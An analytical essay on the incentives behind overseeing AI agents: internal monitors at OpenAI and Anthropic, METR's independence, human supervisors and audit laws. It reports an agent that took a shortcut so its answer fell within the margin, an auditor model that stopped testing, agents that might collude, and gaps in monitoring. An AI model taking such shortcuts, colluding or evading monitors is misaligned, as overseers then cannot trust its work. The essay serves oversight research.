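AI developers use agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, for much of their own programming and research. Another model, the monitor, reads records of the agents' actions and flags anything suspicious for employees to examine. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes one such monitor that OpenAI disclosed in March. It ran on OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Thinking model and reviewed each session after the session had ended.

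OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that had several layers by late October. Probes check a model's internal activity for warning signs, a second model reviews the agent's behaviour, further AI systems investigate, and people respond. OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the system.

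Like the planted pictures of guns in baggage screening, the recorded incidents and simulated attacks would expose a monitor that let everything through. The employees who examine flags could not catch such a monitor, because they see its false alarms but not the cases it passed. However, OpenAI designs these tests, marks them and decides which results to publish. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing misbehaviour by the company's models, together with six reports. The scheme can only cover misbehaviour that somebody noticed.

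Rein and Kaufman (2026) conducted an outside review of OpenAI's monitoring for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reports the gaps they found, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. An earlier exercise by METR (2026) also found weaknesses at Anthropic.

A safeguard can fail without leaving a trace in the records reviewers use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging, so the conversations that should have raised an alarm never reached a reviewer. To a reviewer, this would have looked the same as a period in which nobody asked for anything dangerous. Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, reread everything people had typed during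 the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. A planted test message would have revealed the fault on the first day if somebody had checked whether it appeared in the log.

### Evaluators from outside

Anthropic (2025) asked METR and one of its own teams to review a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, as a trial of a possible accountability process. In October 2026, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team already depends on Anthropic a little, because Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access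 to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that under the new terms Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may disclose that it has done so. Anthropic could veto a review that METR had agreed to write earlier, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic let the review appear and redacted nothing.

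METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with too small a sample and for counting one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but only because other evidence supported it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

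Readers have much less information with which to check METR. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but another evaluator could not repeat the assessment from the published text. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Such tests would let a second evaluator redo a sample of the first one's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

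Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks such ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor. METR's public disagreements suggest that it can criticise Anthropic despite these ties, but they do not show that it has authority Anthropic cannot revoke. An evaluator could lose its access if it embarrasses the company it evaluates, but it loses nothing by overlooking a problem unless somebody else finds it.

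Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), does contain a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment.

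The consulting firm Accenture also evaluates Anthropic from the inside, and Anthropic pays for it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, and no standards for the work exist yet. Anthropic has not announced any of the reforms tested in Gujarat, such as pooled funding and re-measurement, for its arrangement with Accenture.

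| Who does the checking | Who pays | Who is best placed to find what it missed | What it risks by missing something |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor | Developer | Developer's staff and invited testers | Retraining or replacement |
| Employees who examine flags | Developer | Their employer | Whatever their employer decides |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, a nonprofit, with equipment and space from Anthropic | Anthropic | Its reputation |
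| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Its reputation and perhaps the contract |

### What human overseers do in practice

Companies that use AI agents often name a person to supervise them. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

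A supervisor who looked only at the answer, or who checked the method carelessly, would have approved it. Checking the method properly takes time. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take a person about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Supervising agents while they work is even harder, because their plans change and the supervisor has to understand each change in time to stop a mistake.

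Passi and Singh argue that companies tend to give supervisors a pause button without the knowledge, time or authority to use it well. When something goes wrong, the supervisor takes the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented. A fine for laxity would not help in such a case, because it would not give supervisors access to the information they need. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations set aside time for oversight, decide in advance who can halt an agent, and insist on access to its records and on independent review after a failure.

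They also observe that a very reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Regulators in the model by Bova and colleagues also became complacent when companies were safe regardless of what the regulators did.

### What the law asks of auditors

Illinois has the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies behind the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Requiring audits does not in itself give the auditors a reason to be thorough.

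New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on developers' own reports. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and they face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a weak monitor misses an incident, the developer cannot report it and may look safer than a competitor with a better monitor.

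The EU AI Act penalises lax auditors, but only for some systems. Certain high-risk systems, including some that identify people from their faces or other physical features, need a certificate from a "notified body", an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. The authority can suspend or withdraw its approval if the body neglects its duties. Article 99 also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for notified bodies as well as developers. The developers of most other high-risk systems assess those systems themselves.

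Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission oversees general-purpose models such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic. It can evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. A developer can challenge a fine in court, but it has no reason to complain if the Commission fails to inspect its models.

In the United States, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the evaluators' income would no longer depend on the developer. It would also make developers liable if their models harm third parties through unintended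 actions, giving them a stronger reason to buy good monitors. Neither measure would by itself detect a government evaluator who had stopped checking the models.

Licences for evaluators are in dispute. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would not require evaluators to hold a licence. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. With licensing, the government could revoke the licence of a lax evaluator that developers might otherwise be happy to keep hiring. But few organisations have the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, and a regulator that had licensed only three or four might hesitate to revoke a licence.

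### Overseer agents with no stake in the outcome

Another approach is to build AI overseers that gain nothing from the work they oversee. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose this in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* for groups of agents that might collude, for instance by keeping prices high. The overseer would see the agents' messages and actions but receive no share of the reward the agents compete for. Idowu and colleagues also propose rotating the overseers, as some agencies do with human regulators, and barring the team that trains the agents for performance from setting the thresholds for detecting collusion.

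Unlike the bribed referees in the model by Ling and colleagues, an overseer with no stake in the agents' profits cannot gain by sharing them. But it also has no reason to monitor the agents closely unless its training gives it one. In one version of the proposal, the overseer's reward depends solely on the collusion it detects, which raises the same problems as paying regulators a bounty for each violation. Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that agents may file false reports and that verifying a report can take a lot of computing power. They also warn that fully automated oversight may develop blind spots of its own.

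### How well the trust game's assumptions hold

In the trust game by Sun and colleagues, many investors decide separately whether to punish, and punishers displace lax investors only once they are in the majority. An AI monitor may instead run as thousands of copies of one model. The operator can make every copy stricter or laxer at once by retraining or replacing that model, without a majority having to form first. In the trust game, the remaining punishers would fine an investor who turned lax, but if every copy of the monitor turned lax, no strict copies would remain to flag the change.

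Copies of the same model also do little to catch one another's mistakes, because they are likely to miss the same violations. Monitors from different developers would probably do somewhat better, although different models share many errors too. Outside evaluators are separate organisations, but there are few of them, and one of them, METR, has reviewed both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The game also assumes that overseers copy their highest-earning peers. This describes commercial audit firms fairly well, and it favours lenient firms if developers choose and pay their auditors. An AI monitor earns nothing, but its operator's buying decisions can also favour lenient monitors. Suppose a developer can buy a monitor that costs 10 cents per session and catches 90% of violations, or one that costs 1 cent and catches 50%. If one session in 10,000 contains a violation, the better monitor costs an extra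 $900 per 10,000 sessions and catches 0.4 more violations on average, which works out to $2,250 for each additional catch.

A developer that cares only about its own losses will pay this if

share of misses that come to light × loss from each > $2,250.

If each miss that comes to light costs the developer $10,000, the better monitor is worth buying only when more than 22.5% of misses come to light. At $100,000 per miss, the threshold falls to 2.25%. These prices are invented, but the same comparison applies to any pair of monitors. Liability for harm to third parties would raise the developer's loss per discovered miss, and independent re-checks would raise the share of misses that come to light.

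A developer suffers directly when an internal AI agent sabotages the developer's code or research, much as an investor in the trust game loses money to a dishonest trustee. The game therefore describes a developer monitoring its internal agents better than it describes an auditor or a developer whose product harms strangers.

Punishers in the game know immediately which investors are lax. A developer can come close to this by testing its monitors on cases with known answers. Outsiders usually cannot, because they see only what the developer publishes or lets them inspect. Even the developer may not notice when a safeguard is off, as the contractor chats at Anthropic show. To know as much as the game's punishers, a regulator would need its own test cases and the right to run them on the developer's monitors.

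The game's result holds only if fines change behaviour. For an AI monitor, retraining takes the place of a fine, and it can work better because it alters every copy. Retraining can also teach the wrong behaviour. Fixed rewards led the auditor trained by Agarwal and colleagues to stop testing. Penalties that depend on a monitor's record are easier to escape. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could release a slightly altered version of a penalised agent under a new name, and nobody has settled how large a change makes it a different agent.

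In all these arrangements, the power to penalise a lax monitor belongs to whoever trains, hires or licenses it. Evaluators do not fine one another, and the nearest thing to peer punishment is public criticism like Gyges's. Those who oversee AI monitors are therefore more like the government in the model by Bova and colleagues, which pays regulators and takes the money back when they miss something, than like Sun and colleagues' investors.

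That could change as agents from different companies deal with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules, but none can change the others' agents. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company in either of the last two settings cannot retrain another company's lax monitor. It can refuse to deal with that company or report it, but either step hurts the company that takes it if few others do the same, so these settings may again need a majority of punishers.
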